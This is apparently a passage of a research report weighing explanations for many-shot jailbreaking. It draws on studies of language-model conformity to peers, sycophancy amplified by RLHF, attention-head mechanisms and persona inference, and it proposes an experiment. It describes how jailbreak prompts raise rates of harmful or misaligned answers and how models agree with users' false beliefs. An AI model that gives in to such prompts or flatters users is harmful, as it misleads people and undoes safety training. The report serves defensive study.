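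These rates include any wrong answer, even one that nobody in the group had given. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counted only answers that matched the group's. It tested base and post-trained versions of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, alongside one to nine other participants. Llama 3 8B adopted the group's answer more often as the group grew, on both factual and opinion questions. When the others gave randomly chosen wrong answers as a control, the model's accuracy barely fell as more of them spoke, so the errors had to agree to mislead it.

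Current models conform too. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model first filled in the blank in ten sentences, 100 times each, to show which words it favored. It then chose between its favorite and an alternative, first alone and then after reading that 1, 2, 5 or 10 other participants had all picked the word it chose less often. The table shows how much more often the models picked that word when ten others had picked it.

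| Alternative to the model's favorite word | Average increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Another word the model often used itself | 49 |
| A word it never used, close in meaning | 30 |
| A word it never used, moderately close | 24 |
| A word it never used, far in meaning | 0 |

For words the models already used, one other participant was enough for an increase of 22 points. Going from five participants to ten changed the averages by less than 3 points.

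Rajasekaran and Vasileiou associate the first row with informational influence and the others with normative influence, though they don't claim that the models feel pressure. But the rows could all have the same cause. If the group adds 3 to the log odds of whatever answer it gives, a word with a starting probability of 20% rises to 83%, a word at 1% rises to 17%, and a word at 0.001% rises only to 0.02%. Both a model that treats the group as evidence and one that gives agreement a fixed value would behave this way. The effect was limited, however, since these models almost never chose a word far from their own judgment, whereas Asch's participants often named a line that was plainly wrong.

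### Uncertainty

Someone who treats a group's answers as evidence should rely on them more when unsure. Zhu and colleagues found that the models they tested conformed more on questions where their initial confidence was low. Llama 3 8B also conformed more in subjects where it was less accurate (a correlation of −0.78 across 57 school and university subjects). However, someone with no firm opinion also finds it easier to give in to please others, so this result only slightly favors informational influence.

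*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) tests conformity more exactly by giving models evidence of known strength. Nine models made medical, legal and investment decisions after receiving one private clue and the decisions of one to three advisers. The prompt stated how often clues and advisers were right, so Bayes' rule gives the correct weight for each. The models usually chose the more probable option, and their confidence rose with the evidence. In the medical and investment tasks, they gave too little weight to all sources. In the legal task, where clues and advisers were right only 55% of the time, they gave the advisers more than 1.55 times the correct weight and their own clue only 0.81 times.

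The paper calls this overweighting "normative-like", but the advisers could not offer approval. If the weights multiply log odds, as is usual in such models, a weight of 1.55 means treating the legal experts as right about 58% of the time instead of 55%. A language model could easily do that because it expects experts to be more accurate than stated in the prompt. The uncertain task was also the only legal one, so uncertainty may not have caused the overweighting.

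Models do not carefully weigh a group's evidence, though. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reports that unanimous wrong peers lead models away from correct answers much more than unanimous correct peers lead them away from wrong ones. If models are usually less sure of their wrong answers, careful weighing should make those answers easier to change.

### Who is speaking

In another version of BenchForm, the six participants answered five earlier questions correctly before all giving the same wrong answer. Llama 3 70B's error rate rose from 15% without this record to 44% with it. A record of correct answers is evidence that the participants are reliable, but not that they will approve of agreement, so this increase looks like informational influence. However, the same record lowered Gemma 2 27B's error rate from 40% to 28%.

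Weng and colleagues also reversed the procedure, so that the group was wrong on the earlier questions and right on the last one. The largest models from five model series abandoned their correct answers 47% of the time on average. Wanting to fit in can't explain this, because the group had just given the answer the model would have given alone. Distrust of the group explains it better, although a group's past errors are a poor reason for a model to drop an answer it had reached on its own.

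Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, attributed earlier answers to friends, human experts or other language models. The four models they tested followed the experts most, even when the experts were wrong. People have more reason to want approval from friends than from experts they don't know, so this result also suggests that the models treat earlier answers as evidence rather than conform to gain approval.

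Models can also conform less rationally, favoring peers from their own group even when the group labels give no information about accuracy. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on questions they had already answered correctly. Seven peers then gave the same wrong answer. Without labels, the models adopted it 13.3% of the time. When the prompt assigned the model to "Group Blue", the rate was 16.4% with peers from Group Blue and 4.2% with peers from Group Green.

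A group's color doesn't indicate whether its members are right, so a model that only weighed evidence should ignore it. The models' bias toward their own group is therefore some of the best evidence that they respond to social relationships as such. People show the same bias more strongly. In a 1990 experiment by Abrams and colleagues, conformity rose from 32% to 58% when the majority belonged to the participant's own group and fell to 8% when it belonged to another. The models' behavior isn't good evidence that they want approval, because they followed wrong majorities of AI assistants more often (17.4%) than wrong majorities of humans (11.8%), even though human approval played a large part in their training. When Soffer and colleagues let the models reason before answering, conformity without group labels halved to 6.7% and most of the effects of the labels disappeared.

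In Asch's experiment, a single ally cut errors to a quarter, but an ally made almost no difference to these models on average. Conformity was 14.1% when one of the seven peers gave the correct answer. The four largest models conformed slightly less, but some smaller ones conformed more. The small and medium-sized models gave up the wrong answer mainly when allies nearly outnumbered the other peers, as if the models were counting answers. Zhu and colleagues found a larger effect in their Gemma and Llama models, which conformed clearly less when an added participant gave a different wrong answer.

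### The same answers without speakers

In most of these experiments, adding people to the group also adds copies of the wrong answer to the prompt. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) separated these effects by keeping the answers and removing the people. Six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters answered a question, read six inserted lines and answered again. In the main condition, each line stated only that a particular wrong option was the answer. The table gives the share of initially correct answers that became wrong.

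| Text between the two answers | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Six wrong statements with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same statements from numbered people | 57.4% |
| Similar statements from named people, in a conversational tone | 66.8% |
| The same statements from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Naming ordinary people didn't increase the effect, so most of the conformity in this experiment didn't depend on a group. The result held when Hu and Qu paraphrased the statements and when they hid the answer options. It nearly disappeared when the statements named an option that didn't exist, which rules out a general loss of confidence as the cause.

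The condition without speakers might measure agreement with the user, since a bare statement in a chat can look like the user's own opinion. Hu and Qu's other controls make this unlikely to be the whole cause. Models still changed 67.7% of their correct answers when the wrong answer appeared in a log labeled as corrupted, and 80.4% when it was labeled as a retrieved reference. They conclude that models treat the inserted text as evidence. But in a smaller test on two models, 52% of correct answers still changed when the statements were described as an unrelated random string. A random string shouldn't count as evidence, so simple copying probably contributes too.

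#### Repetition or independent sources

Hu and Qu also compared repeating a statement several times with attributing the same statement to several named speakers. A single line changed 91.6% of correct answers when it had no speaker and 51.3% when it had a named speaker. Six lines changed 74.7% when they repeated the statement and 62.7% when each came from a different speaker.

The wrong answer became more persuasive when more speakers gave it and less persuasive when it was repeated more, which is roughly how a reader who cares about independent sources would respond. But six different speakers were still less persuasive than a single unattributed line. We wouldn't expect that from a model that weighed evidence sensibly, or from one that wanted to fit in.

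Zhu and colleagues also found that conformity fell substantially when they replaced the list of participants' identical answers with one sentence from an organizer saying that all of them had chosen that option. The size of the group and its opinion stayed the same. In one example, Llama 3 8B's attention had concentrated on the repeated answers, and the summary reduced this. Attention weights from one prompt don't establish a cause, but the behavioral result fits the attention heads described earlier in the report, which copy previous answers. The result is difficult to explain by a motive to conform, since the group could approve or disapprove just as much after the summary.

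### Public and secret votes

The results so far mostly concern questions with correct answers, where following others can help a model answer correctly. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) uses a decision with no correct answer. In the prompt, the model is a participant in a meeting of 20 people who will vote on whether to display a banana or an apple. The prompt assigns it a private preference for one fruit and states that several colleagues prefer the other. Only the stated consequences of the vote change between versions of the prompt.

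With four colleagues, four of the six models followed the others more often when the ballot was public than when it was secret. Five models followed the others more often when the vote would count in their performance review. This increase was large for GPT-5.1, which hardly reacted to a public ballot alone. Four models also followed more often when they would keep working with the same colleagues. Llama 3.1 8B reacted to none of these changes, and Llama 3.1 70B already followed the others every time in a public vote.

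This is the most direct evidence for a motive to conform, because a public ballot makes approval more important without giving any information about which fruit is better. But Bito and colleagues used nearly the same prompt for all 120 repetitions of each condition, with little or no randomness in the output for most of the models, so the repetitions are weak evidence of how the models would vote on other matters.

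Bito and colleagues also subtracted Llama 3.1 70B's activations for a secret ballot from those for a public one, and made a similar comparison between prompts where the model's colleagues had seen the room and prompts where they hadn't. In the first 25 or so layers, the two differences pointed in different directions. They suggest that normative and informational conformity have different internal causes. But one pair of prompts varied a sentence about ballots and the other varied a sentence about the room, so the differences in early layers would diverge even if the model ignored both sentences when voting. A better comparison would use several wordings of each condition and check whether steering along each direction changes the vote.

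None of these experiments reversed the incentive by telling the model that the others admire dissent.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong, is a stronger candidate for a social motive. People much like the user have judged the model's answers and decided which ones to reward, while a scripted peer has no influence over its training. Soffer and colleagues argue on these grounds for treating sycophancy and conformity to peers as separate tendencies.

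In 2023, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* reported that, in a set of human comparisons used for training, matching the user's beliefs was one of the most consistent predictors of which answer people preferred. People also favored truthful answers in these comparisons.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how such a preference can grow during training. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Developers fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers. In the usual version, the difference in reward between two answers is the log odds that people prefer one to the other. The language model then learns to earn more reward without moving too far from where it started. The ideal result is:

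new probability of an answer ∝ old probability · e^(β · r)

Training increases agreement with false beliefs when answers that agree with them have a higher average value of e^(β · r) than answers that correct them, where r is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly training pushes toward reward.

For example, suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time before training, and raters prefer the agreeing answer in 55% of comparisons. The difference in reward is log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If all agreeing answers get the same reward and all corrections get the same lower one, then after training the model agrees 23% of the time at β = 1, 41% at β = 5 and 65% at β = 10. A slight bias among raters can therefore become a strong tendency in the model. A model that agreed only 0.1% of the time before training would still agree less than 1% of the time at β = 10, because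 this kind of training strengthens tendencies the model already has.

The bias in real data does seem slight. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, analyzed three collections of human comparisons, using a language model to grade how far each answer supported the user's claims. People preferred the more supportive answer more often than the less supportive one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, 8.6 points in votes from the Chatbot Arena website and 1.5 points in a collection from five countries. Much of the preference concerned valid claims, where agreement is appropriate. On false claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in the Chatbot Arena data and slightly negative in the five-country data.

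Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple account in which raters teach models to flatter. The results do weaken the idea that people generally prefer flattery. But Shapira and colleagues show mathematically why a weak preference could still matter, and a model trained on many valid claims might learn more broadly that agreement earns reward.

Other parts of training and use can add to the effect. Many developers now use language models as graders, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with graders that emphasized values such as supportiveness. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the graders played down those values. The researchers deliberately picked values likely to have this effect, so the result shows that graders can increase inappropriate agreement, but not that they usually do. Across 14 models,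 placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points. Long analytical text without personal content slightly lowered it, so length wasn't the cause of the increase.

#### What happens inside the model

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that some attention heads in Google's Gemma-3 carry information about whether the model is about to give in to a user who disputes its answer. When the model answers again, these heads focus on the later part of the conversation, where the user disagrees, while other heads spread their attention more evenly. Steering the activations of attention heads changed how sycophantic the model was, so the heads probably affect the behavior. But a model would also have to attend to an objection to consider it fairly, so the heads' focus doesn't show whether the model is seeking the user's approval.

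*Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models* (2026) compares pressure from a user with pressure from a group in Llama 3.1 8B. Both moved the activations away from those for neutral prompts, in directions less than 90 degrees apart. The paper attributes this to a shared "compliance subspace". The evidence is a correlation on a simplified map of the activations. Both kinds of pressure also push the model toward an answer it would otherwise reject, which could make the directions somewhat similar without a common social cause.

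Human feedback can increase sycophancy, as Shapira and colleagues describe, but Zhu and colleagues' results show that models also agree with users without it. On a set of trivia questions, the base version of Llama 3 8B repeated a user's wrong answer 63% of the time, compared with 25% for the post-trained version. All four base models also conformed to groups more than their post-trained versions did. Base models haven't been rewarded for pleasing anyone, so much of this agreement must come from predicting text, in which an answer that has already appeared is likely to appear again.

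### Rewarded by approval or seeking it

A model may not be seeking approval even when approval has shaped its behavior. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behavior more likely, and a habit of agreeing can earn as much reward during training as a deliberate effort to please. Similarly, a child who was praised for saying "thank you" may later say it out of habit, without seeking praise.

A habit of agreeing and a goal of pleasing the user lead to different behavior when the user doesn't want agreement. Suppose a user says the capital of Australia is Sydney and adds that they love being corrected. A model that wants approval should correct this user more readily than others, while a model with a simple habit of agreeing should treat them all the same. Even so, a correction wouldn't prove that the model wants approval. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that raters preferred supportive answers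 more strongly when the user seemed closed to disagreement. Training on such data could teach a model a more detailed habit of agreeing with stubborn users and correcting open-minded ones. Stronger evidence would come from a new situation in which the model had to work out what would please the user.

Existing experiments show that models respond to users' opinions and profiles, and that training can reward this. These findings make it very plausible that models learn to adapt to users, but the experiments rarely test whether a model represents approval as something to obtain.

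### A character who wants to fit in

A mixed possibility is that the model has no motive to conform but plays a character who does, as in the persona account. In Bito and colleagues' fruit vote, the prompt gives the model a name, colleagues and sometimes a performance review. A model that predicts how an employee in this position would vote should follow the group more in public. Soffer and colleagues explain the effect of group colors similarly, calling it a bias without a motive. Human writing often shows people trusting their own group and doubting outsiders, so a model can reproduce the bias without belonging to a group.

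Such a character could pass even the demanding test of finding an unfamiliar way to win approval, because a good simulation of somebody who wants to be liked would look for new ways to be liked. Passing that test would therefore be evidence of a motive somewhere in the system, but it wouldn't show whether the motive belongs to the character or to the network that simulates it.

An experimenter could test whether the motive to conform is simulated as part of a character or belongs to the network by keeping the meeting the same and changing the character. If the participant in the fruit vote is someone who has never cared what colleagues think, a simulated motive should disappear, and making the ballot public should no longer affect the vote. A motive in the network should persist across many such characters. Weng and colleagues ran a related test by telling models that they were independent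 thinkers. The share of questions that the models answered correctly both alone and after hearing from groups with good or bad records rose from 29% to 40% for Llama 3 70B and from 58% to 69% for Qwen2 72B. Conformity thus depends partly on the assigned character, but the instruction also told the models how to behave, and much of the effect remained.

The two motives could also differ in whose approval they seek. The colleagues in the fruit vote exist only in the prompt, whereas training rewarded the model for pleasing real raters. A motive learned in training should therefore be to please the user or whatever is grading the model, while a simulated employee should care about the colleagues. Researchers could test which motive is at work by having the user say they hope the character will defy the group, while the story gives the character strong reasons to go along. However, a model that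 did what the user hoped could just be treating that hope as an instruction.

A simpler check is to ask the model how another participant in the same meeting will vote. If a public ballot changes this prediction as much as it changes the model's own vote, the model's knowledge of how people behave would be enough to explain its vote. A match wouldn't rule out a motive to conform, because people who have such a motive can also predict conformity in others.

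### From peers and users to the assistant's own answers

These findings don't transfer directly to many-shot jailbreaking. In most of the experiments, the peers first answer the same question the model is asked, so the model can conform by repeating their answer. In a many-shot prompt, every example answers a different question. The closest parallel is BenchForm's series of earlier questions, but it has only five rounds, which affect the model by showing whether the peers are reliable.

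The examples in a many-shot prompt also usually carry the assistant's own label, whereas a peer is a different speaker. Experiments with AI peers and in-group labels come closer to this than those with human strangers, but an assistant from the same group is still another speaker. Hu and Qu's condition without speakers shows that text can strongly influence a model with no group present, so a social motive is less necessary to explain the many-shot effect.

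Sycophancy means agreeing with a user's opinion, but the user in a basic many-shot prompt doesn't state one. The user does keep asking questions and never objects to the answers, which a model trained to please users could treat as approval. An experimenter could test this on the extroversion questionnaire by having the user respond to each "yes" with mild disappointment in one version and with an equally long remark about the weather in another. If only the disappointment weakened the effect of the examples, that would suggest the user's approval matters, although the disappointment might also serve as a hint that the answers were wrong.

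## Which observations tell the explanations apart?

The explanations of many-shot jailbreaking compete only where they are answers to the same question. In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information: what it computes and why, what procedure it follows, and what physical parts carry out the procedure. For example, describing the gears in a mechanical cash register doesn't contradict the claim that it adds up prices.

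Bigelow and colleagues apply Marr's levels to neural networks. The Bayesian explanation is about what a model computes from the examples, and attention heads are part of how the model computes it. The persona explanation adds that the inference is about the character who is speaking. All three explanations could be true of one model if its attention heads combined the examples in a way that approximated Bayesian inference about a character.

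Explanations at the same level can conflict. For example, the model could be looking up the most similar examples or condensing all of them into one task, and it could be inferring a narrow rule or a whole character. Findings at one level can also rule out claims at another. An attention head that only copies words can't answer evenly balanced yes/no questions, so it can't be the whole procedure behind the inference.

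Informational influence doesn't compete with the Bayesian account either, because it is itself a kind of inference. Normative influence is a true rival, and we can express the difference by adding a term to Bigelow and colleagues' log-odds model:

log odds = b + γ · N^(1−α) + κ · A

Here A is how much more approval the model expects for agreeing with the examples than for disagreeing, and κ is how much that approval affects its choice. Suppose the prior and the examples together give log odds of 1, a 73% probability of agreeing, and κ is 1. If others will approve of agreement (A = 1), the probability rises to 88%. If nobody will know (A = 0), it stays at 73%, and if others admire dissent (A = −1), it falls to 50%. Without a motive to conform, κ is zero and the probability is 73% in all three cases.

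Adding examples can't reveal κ, because a longer run of examples may increase both the evidence and the expected approval.

### Why a power law decides little

In the simple model from Anil and colleagues, an attention head that averages the examples leaves a gap to the limit proportional to 1/n. A Bayesian learner that estimates continuous quantities produces the same curve. Suppose an extrovert says "yes" to a share p of questions, and the learner estimates this share as q after seeing n answers. Predicting with q instead of p raises the expected negative log-likelihood of the next answer by about:

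(q − p)² / (2p(1 − p))

For a reasonable estimate, the average of (q − p)² is about p(1 − p)/n. The p(1 − p) cancels, which leaves an average excess of 1/(2n). A learner that has to estimate d independent quantities pays this price for each one:

excess ≈ d/(2n)

With 10 quantities (d) and 100 examples (n), the excess is 0.05. The number of quantities changes the height of the curve but not its exponent, which is 1. The formula holds only when n is large compared with d and the true values lie strictly inside their possible range. When every answer is the same, p is at the edge of its range, and Laplace's rule gives an excess of about 1/n instead.

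Choosing between two separate hypotheses produces an exponential decline, which seems to rule it out as the source of a power law. But averaging over many questions can turn exponentials into a power law. Suppose the gap on each question shrinks as e^(−λn), where λ is the strength of the evidence and differs between questions. If λ follows a gamma distribution, a common choice for positive quantities, with shape α and rate n_c, the average gap as a share of its starting value is exactly:

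(1 + n/n_c)^(−α)

This is the delayed power law that Anil and colleagues fitted to the psychopathy questions. With α = 0.5 and n_c = 1, the average gap falls to half after 3 examples, a quarter after 15 and an eighth after 63, even though the gap on each question shrinks exponentially. Real questions may not vary in this way, but we can't rule that out from a plot of averages.

Social impact theory also uses a power law, but a match between its exponent and the one in Bigelow and colleagues' formula would mean little, because the first describes the percentage of people who conform and the second describes log odds. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, the evidence grows as N^(1−α), so an α of 0.5 would give an exponent of 0.5, close to the 0.46 that Latane and Wolf fitted to human line judgments.

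Better curve fitting is unlikely to tell the explanations apart. When Arora and colleagues fitted four formulas to seven real models, the choice of formula changed the typical error by at most 0.034 on any one model. The error varied far more between models, from about 0.07 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.29 for Gemma 2B. Differences between the formulas should be easiest to see on long prompts, but Arora and colleagues left out the last tenth of each context window because many models deteriorated there.

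A plateau would distinguish the explanations better than a power law would. In Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's tests of current models, conformity to peers hardly changed on average between five and ten participants, and GPT-6 Sol conformed less with ten than with five. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.46, ten participants would have 38% more influence than five. In the many-shot experiments, Claude 2.0's compliance was still rising at 205 examples.

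Peer conformity may level off earlier than many-shot jailbreaking because the type of evidence differs. The tenth peer only repeated the previous nine, whereas each new example in a many-shot prompt can reveal something new about the speaker. A model that weighs evidence should level off early when the evidence repeats itself, so the plateau doesn't show that the two effects have different causes.

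### Varied topics

Anil and colleagues tested whether examples about one topic affect requests about another. They ended their prompts with requests for deceptive content. Examples drawn only from the discrimination category did not get the model to comply, while examples drawn from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception.

Bayesian inference explains why the variety of examples could matter more than their number. Suppose a hundred outgoing answers all concern parties. An extrovert would give them, but so would a quiet person who loves parties. If both would give the outgoing answer to 90% of party questions, no number of these examples changes the odds between them. But if the extrovert would give the outgoing answer to 90% of questions about giving speeches and the quiet party lover to only 10%, each outgoing answer about speeches multiplies the odds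 in favor of the extrovert by nine.

The persona account predicts the same thing, because a run of prejudiced answers suggests a prejudiced speaker rather than one who would agree to anything.

However, the two sets differed in more than variety. The mixed set may have included requests that resemble deception, such as ones about fraud. In the samples Anil and colleagues print, the discriminatory answer argues for an opinion, whereas the answers in the other categories are lists of steps. A fairer test would compare several single-topic sets with a mixed set that is equally dissimilar to the final question.

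### Unfamiliar speaker labels

On the insult questions, Anil and colleagues also changed the speaker labels. They swapped the user and assistant labels, translated them into another language, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". These changes moved the intercept substantially but had little effect on the slope.

The model also seemed to learn what new role labels meant. Its activations at labels such as "banana" and "orange" soon came to resemble those at the normal labels. This happened even when the conversation opened with the assistant's turn, which at first led the model to represent the two roles the wrong way round.

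These results count against the idea that an answer affects the model only if it carries the official assistant label. They don't count against the persona account in general, because one speaker still asked and the other still answered under the new names, and the model apparently worked out which label stood for the assistant.

The finding about the slope is also less precise than it seems, because the plotted negative log-likelihoods lie roughly between 120 and 140 and cover only a few dozen examples. This narrow range causes the same problem for the finding that slopes were unchanged after safety training.

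### Warnings and examples of refusal

Anil and colleagues tried to restore refusals by adding text to the prompt. One version added 20 examples in which Claude 2.0 had refused other harmful requests. Another added warnings that the question might be a trick and that the model was free to refuse. With 205 examples of compliance in the prompt, the refusal examples lowered the rate of harmful answers only from 61% to 54%, while the warnings lowered it to 2%.

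The paper's main text describes these as deceptive requests, but its appendix describes them as 256 requests from all four categories. The appendix is probably right, because Claude 2.0's rate at 205 examples was 73% on deceptive requests and averaged 59% across the four categories.

Simple counting would produce the weak effect of the refusals. If each refusal cancels one compliant answer, 20 refusals still leave a surplus of 185 compliant answers. The effect of the warnings is harder to explain by counting, since they contain no answers for an attention head to carry forward. A Bayesian reasoner could give them great weight if an assistant usually refuses in texts that contain such warnings.

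The result also fits a motive to conform, because a warning indicates what somebody would approve of, while more refusals only add examples of what assistants do.

However, the position of the added text could explain the whole difference. The refusals came at the start of the prompt, while the warnings came at the start and again at the end, after the final question. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, a single refusal did little at the start, but at the end it was nearly as effective as the warnings were for Claude 2.0.

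A fair comparison would test each kind of text in each position. On the extroversion questionnaire, an experimenter could add a reminder to answer as oneself or a few of an introvert's answers, at the start or the end. If only the position mattered, the difference between warnings and refusals would not be evidence about norms.

### What each account predicts

The table compares the accounts on these three contrasts and on two others that earlier studies suggest. A dagger marks a claim inferred from an account but not stated in its published versions.

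| Contrast | Inference about the text | Attention heads | Change of character | Motive to conform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One topic or several in the examples | Several topics carry over better† | Several carry over better if heads pass on a general task; neither does if they look up similar cases† | Several suggest a generally compliant character† | Several show more of what the others would approve of† |
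| New labels for the same roles | Intercept may move, slope stays† | Slope stays once the model has learned the labels† | Slope stays if the model still recognizes the Assistant's role† | Slope stays, because the speakers are the same† |
| Warnings or refusals in the same position | Whichever is better evidence of a coming refusal works better† | Refusals work better, because they supply answers to carry forward† | Warnings work better if they point to the Assistant's values† | Warnings work better, because they indicate approval† |
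| Public or secret answer | No difference, unless people in similar texts conform more in public† | No difference if the heads only carry answers forward† | A difference only if the character cares about approval† | More agreement in public |
| Traits that the examples don't show | They shift if the inferred concept includes them† | No shift from copying; a shift is possible if heads carry a broad task† | Related traits shift too | They shift only if the others would approve† |

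At least one version of each explanation fits the results on topics and labels, so we can't use those results to choose between them. Better tests are whether an audience affects the model's answers and whether the examples change unrelated traits. We wouldn't expect an audience to matter if the model is only continuing the pattern of earlier answers, or unrelated traits to change if it has learned only a narrow rule.

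### The same answers from a different source

If the examples are evidence about the Assistant, they should matter less when they come from somebody else. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* by presenting the same eight pieces of reckless advice, about money or extreme sports, in different ways. In one version, they were an assistant's answers to earlier questions, and in another they were excerpts from documents to consult. The model then answered 64 other questions, many about unrelated subjects such as philosophy or its own wishes.

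Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of misaligned answers stayed below 1% when the advice came from documents and was about 30 percentage points higher when it came from an assistant. The gap was almost as large on the 35 questions unrelated to money or danger, and it appeared with all ten sets of examples. The same question-and-answer pairs had no effect when the prompt labeled them as other people's cases, so the layout alone wasn't enough to cause the gap.

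This is hard to explain if harmful text works just by being in the prompt. It is compatible with Hu and Qu's finding that models often adopted a wrong answer even from a log labeled as corrupted. In that experiment, the inserted text answered the question the model faced, so the model only had to copy it, whereas copying reckless financial advice wouldn't answer a question about philosophy.

The persona account predicts the spread to unrelated questions. Liu and colleagues point out that ordinary instruction-following could also produce their results, since ending a prompt with an open turn for the assistant is an implicit request for more of the same. They found no single internal mechanism, and an attempt to produce the effect by steering the model's activations failed.

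They also placed the advice either in the assistant's own earlier turns or in the output of a software tool. Neither placement had much effect unless the final message asked the model to continue in the same way. With that request, Gemini gave misaligned answers about 45 percentage points more often with either placement. When the advice came from the assistant's turns, Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers in 35% of cases with the financial advice and 19% with the sports advice, but the rate was below 2% when the advice came from a tool. The source of the advice therefore mattered for Grok but made little difference for Gemini, so the best explanation may differ between models.

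Several models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, showed no such gap between assistant answers and documents. On Gemini, the effect of the financial examples was strongest with two to eight examples and weakened in longer prompts, as the model refused more often. Many-shot jailbreaking instead gets stronger with more examples, so these results may not apply to prompts with hundreds of them.

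### An experiment with harmless traits

A better experiment would use long prompts, keep the examples identical, and vary the speaker and the audience separately. The extroversion questionnaire would be suitable, with "yes" as the outgoing answer to half the questions and "no" to the other half. The tested models should start with a low probability of outgoing answers, so that it has room to rise.

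Each prompt would end by asking the model a new question about itself. An opening statement would attribute the earlier answers to one of four sources:

- the assistant itself, in earlier sessions
- many people, each of whom answered one question without seeing the other answers
- one person, who answered every question
- a program that picked a personality at random and generated answers to match.

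If the program picked each answer at random, a hundred outgoing answers in a row would have a probability of 1 in 2^100, and a model that weighed evidence would have good reason to disbelieve the statement. The program should therefore pick a personality first, which explains the pattern but gives no evidence about the assistant or anyone else.

The prompt would also tell the model one of three things about its audience: that nobody will see its answer, that people who have read the earlier answers will see it, or that those readers will see it and admire anyone who disagrees with the examples. Bito and colleagues showed that a single sentence can make this kind of change, but the experiment should use many wordings, because irrelevant details can affect the result. In their study, four of six models were more likely to follow a colleague whom others had supported in earlier meetings. Three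 of the six were then more likely to follow a different colleague who wore a shirt of the same color.

Four sources and three audiences make 12 versions of the prompt. Testing each version at eight lengths, from 1 to 128 examples, with 100 final questions at each length takes 9,600 measurements for each trait and model. These take little compute because each requires only the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

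#### What the slopes would show

The experimenters should look at the curves for individual questions as well as the average, since averaging can hide both sudden switches and exponential declines. If the slope were the same for all four sources, including the program, the simplest explanation would be that the model continues the pattern no matter who produced it. That result would count against both self-consistency and peer influence, provided the model could, when asked, correctly state where the answers came from.

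A steeper slope for the assistant's own answers would favor the persona account or something like Bem's self-perception. The experimenters could check whether the model had inferred a character or only a rule by adding questions about traits the examples don't show, such as an interest in bungee jumping.

Comparing many people with one person helps separate peer influence from character inference because the two explanations predict opposite results. Informational and normative influence should both be stronger when a hundred people each give one outgoing answer than when one person gives all hundred, because more people agree. But a hundred answers from one person describe a single character in much more detail, so if the model imitates a character it recognizes in the text, the single person should have more effect.

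If the audience affected the model's answers, that would be evidence for normative influence, especially if the model agreed with the examples less often when its readers admired dissent. If the model agreed more often in public, but no less often when readers admired dissent, it would more likely have learned that people tend to agree in public. Even if both effects appeared, the model could be simulating a character, so the experimenters should also ask it to predict another participant's answer.

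The motive to conform could also make the slope steeper if the model expected more approval for joining a longer run of answers. A difference between the public and secret slopes would therefore help tell the explanations apart, even if the two curves started at the same height.

#### Looking inside the model

The experimenters could also measure how the model's activations move along a direction for extroversion. They should calculate this direction from the model's answers to single questions, because Bigelow and colleagues found, to their surprise, that directions calculated from prompts with several examples steered behavior more weakly.

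If the activations just before the final answer moved equally far along this direction for all four sources, the direction might only reflect what the text is about. If they moved much further when the answers were the assistant's own, that would suggest a change in how the model represents its own character. Neither result would show that the shift causes the answer. To test that, the experimenters would have to remove the shift and see whether the examples still had their effect.

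Removing attention heads would test the procedure. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) did this for a different jailbreak on Llama 2 7B Chat. Removing some heads made the model give harmful answers less often, while removing others made it give them more often. In the questionnaire experiment, the researchers would identify induction heads and function-vector heads on unrelated tasks, as Yin and Steinhardt did, and compare the effects of removing them with the effect of removing random heads.

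If removing the function-vector heads flattened the slope for every source, the four versions would probably share a mechanism. If it eliminated the effect of the examples but not the effect of the audience, expected approval would seem to influence the answer through a different mechanism. Neither result would distinguish a rule from a character, because the same heads could carry both. That would require the questions about unrelated traits.

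The experiment should include several model families because Gemini and Grok reacted so differently to the source of the advice. Removing heads and measuring activations requires access to a model's internals, so outside researchers would have to use open-weight models for that part. They could still compare sources and audiences on closed models by counting answers over repeated trials, as Rajasekaran and Vasileiou did.
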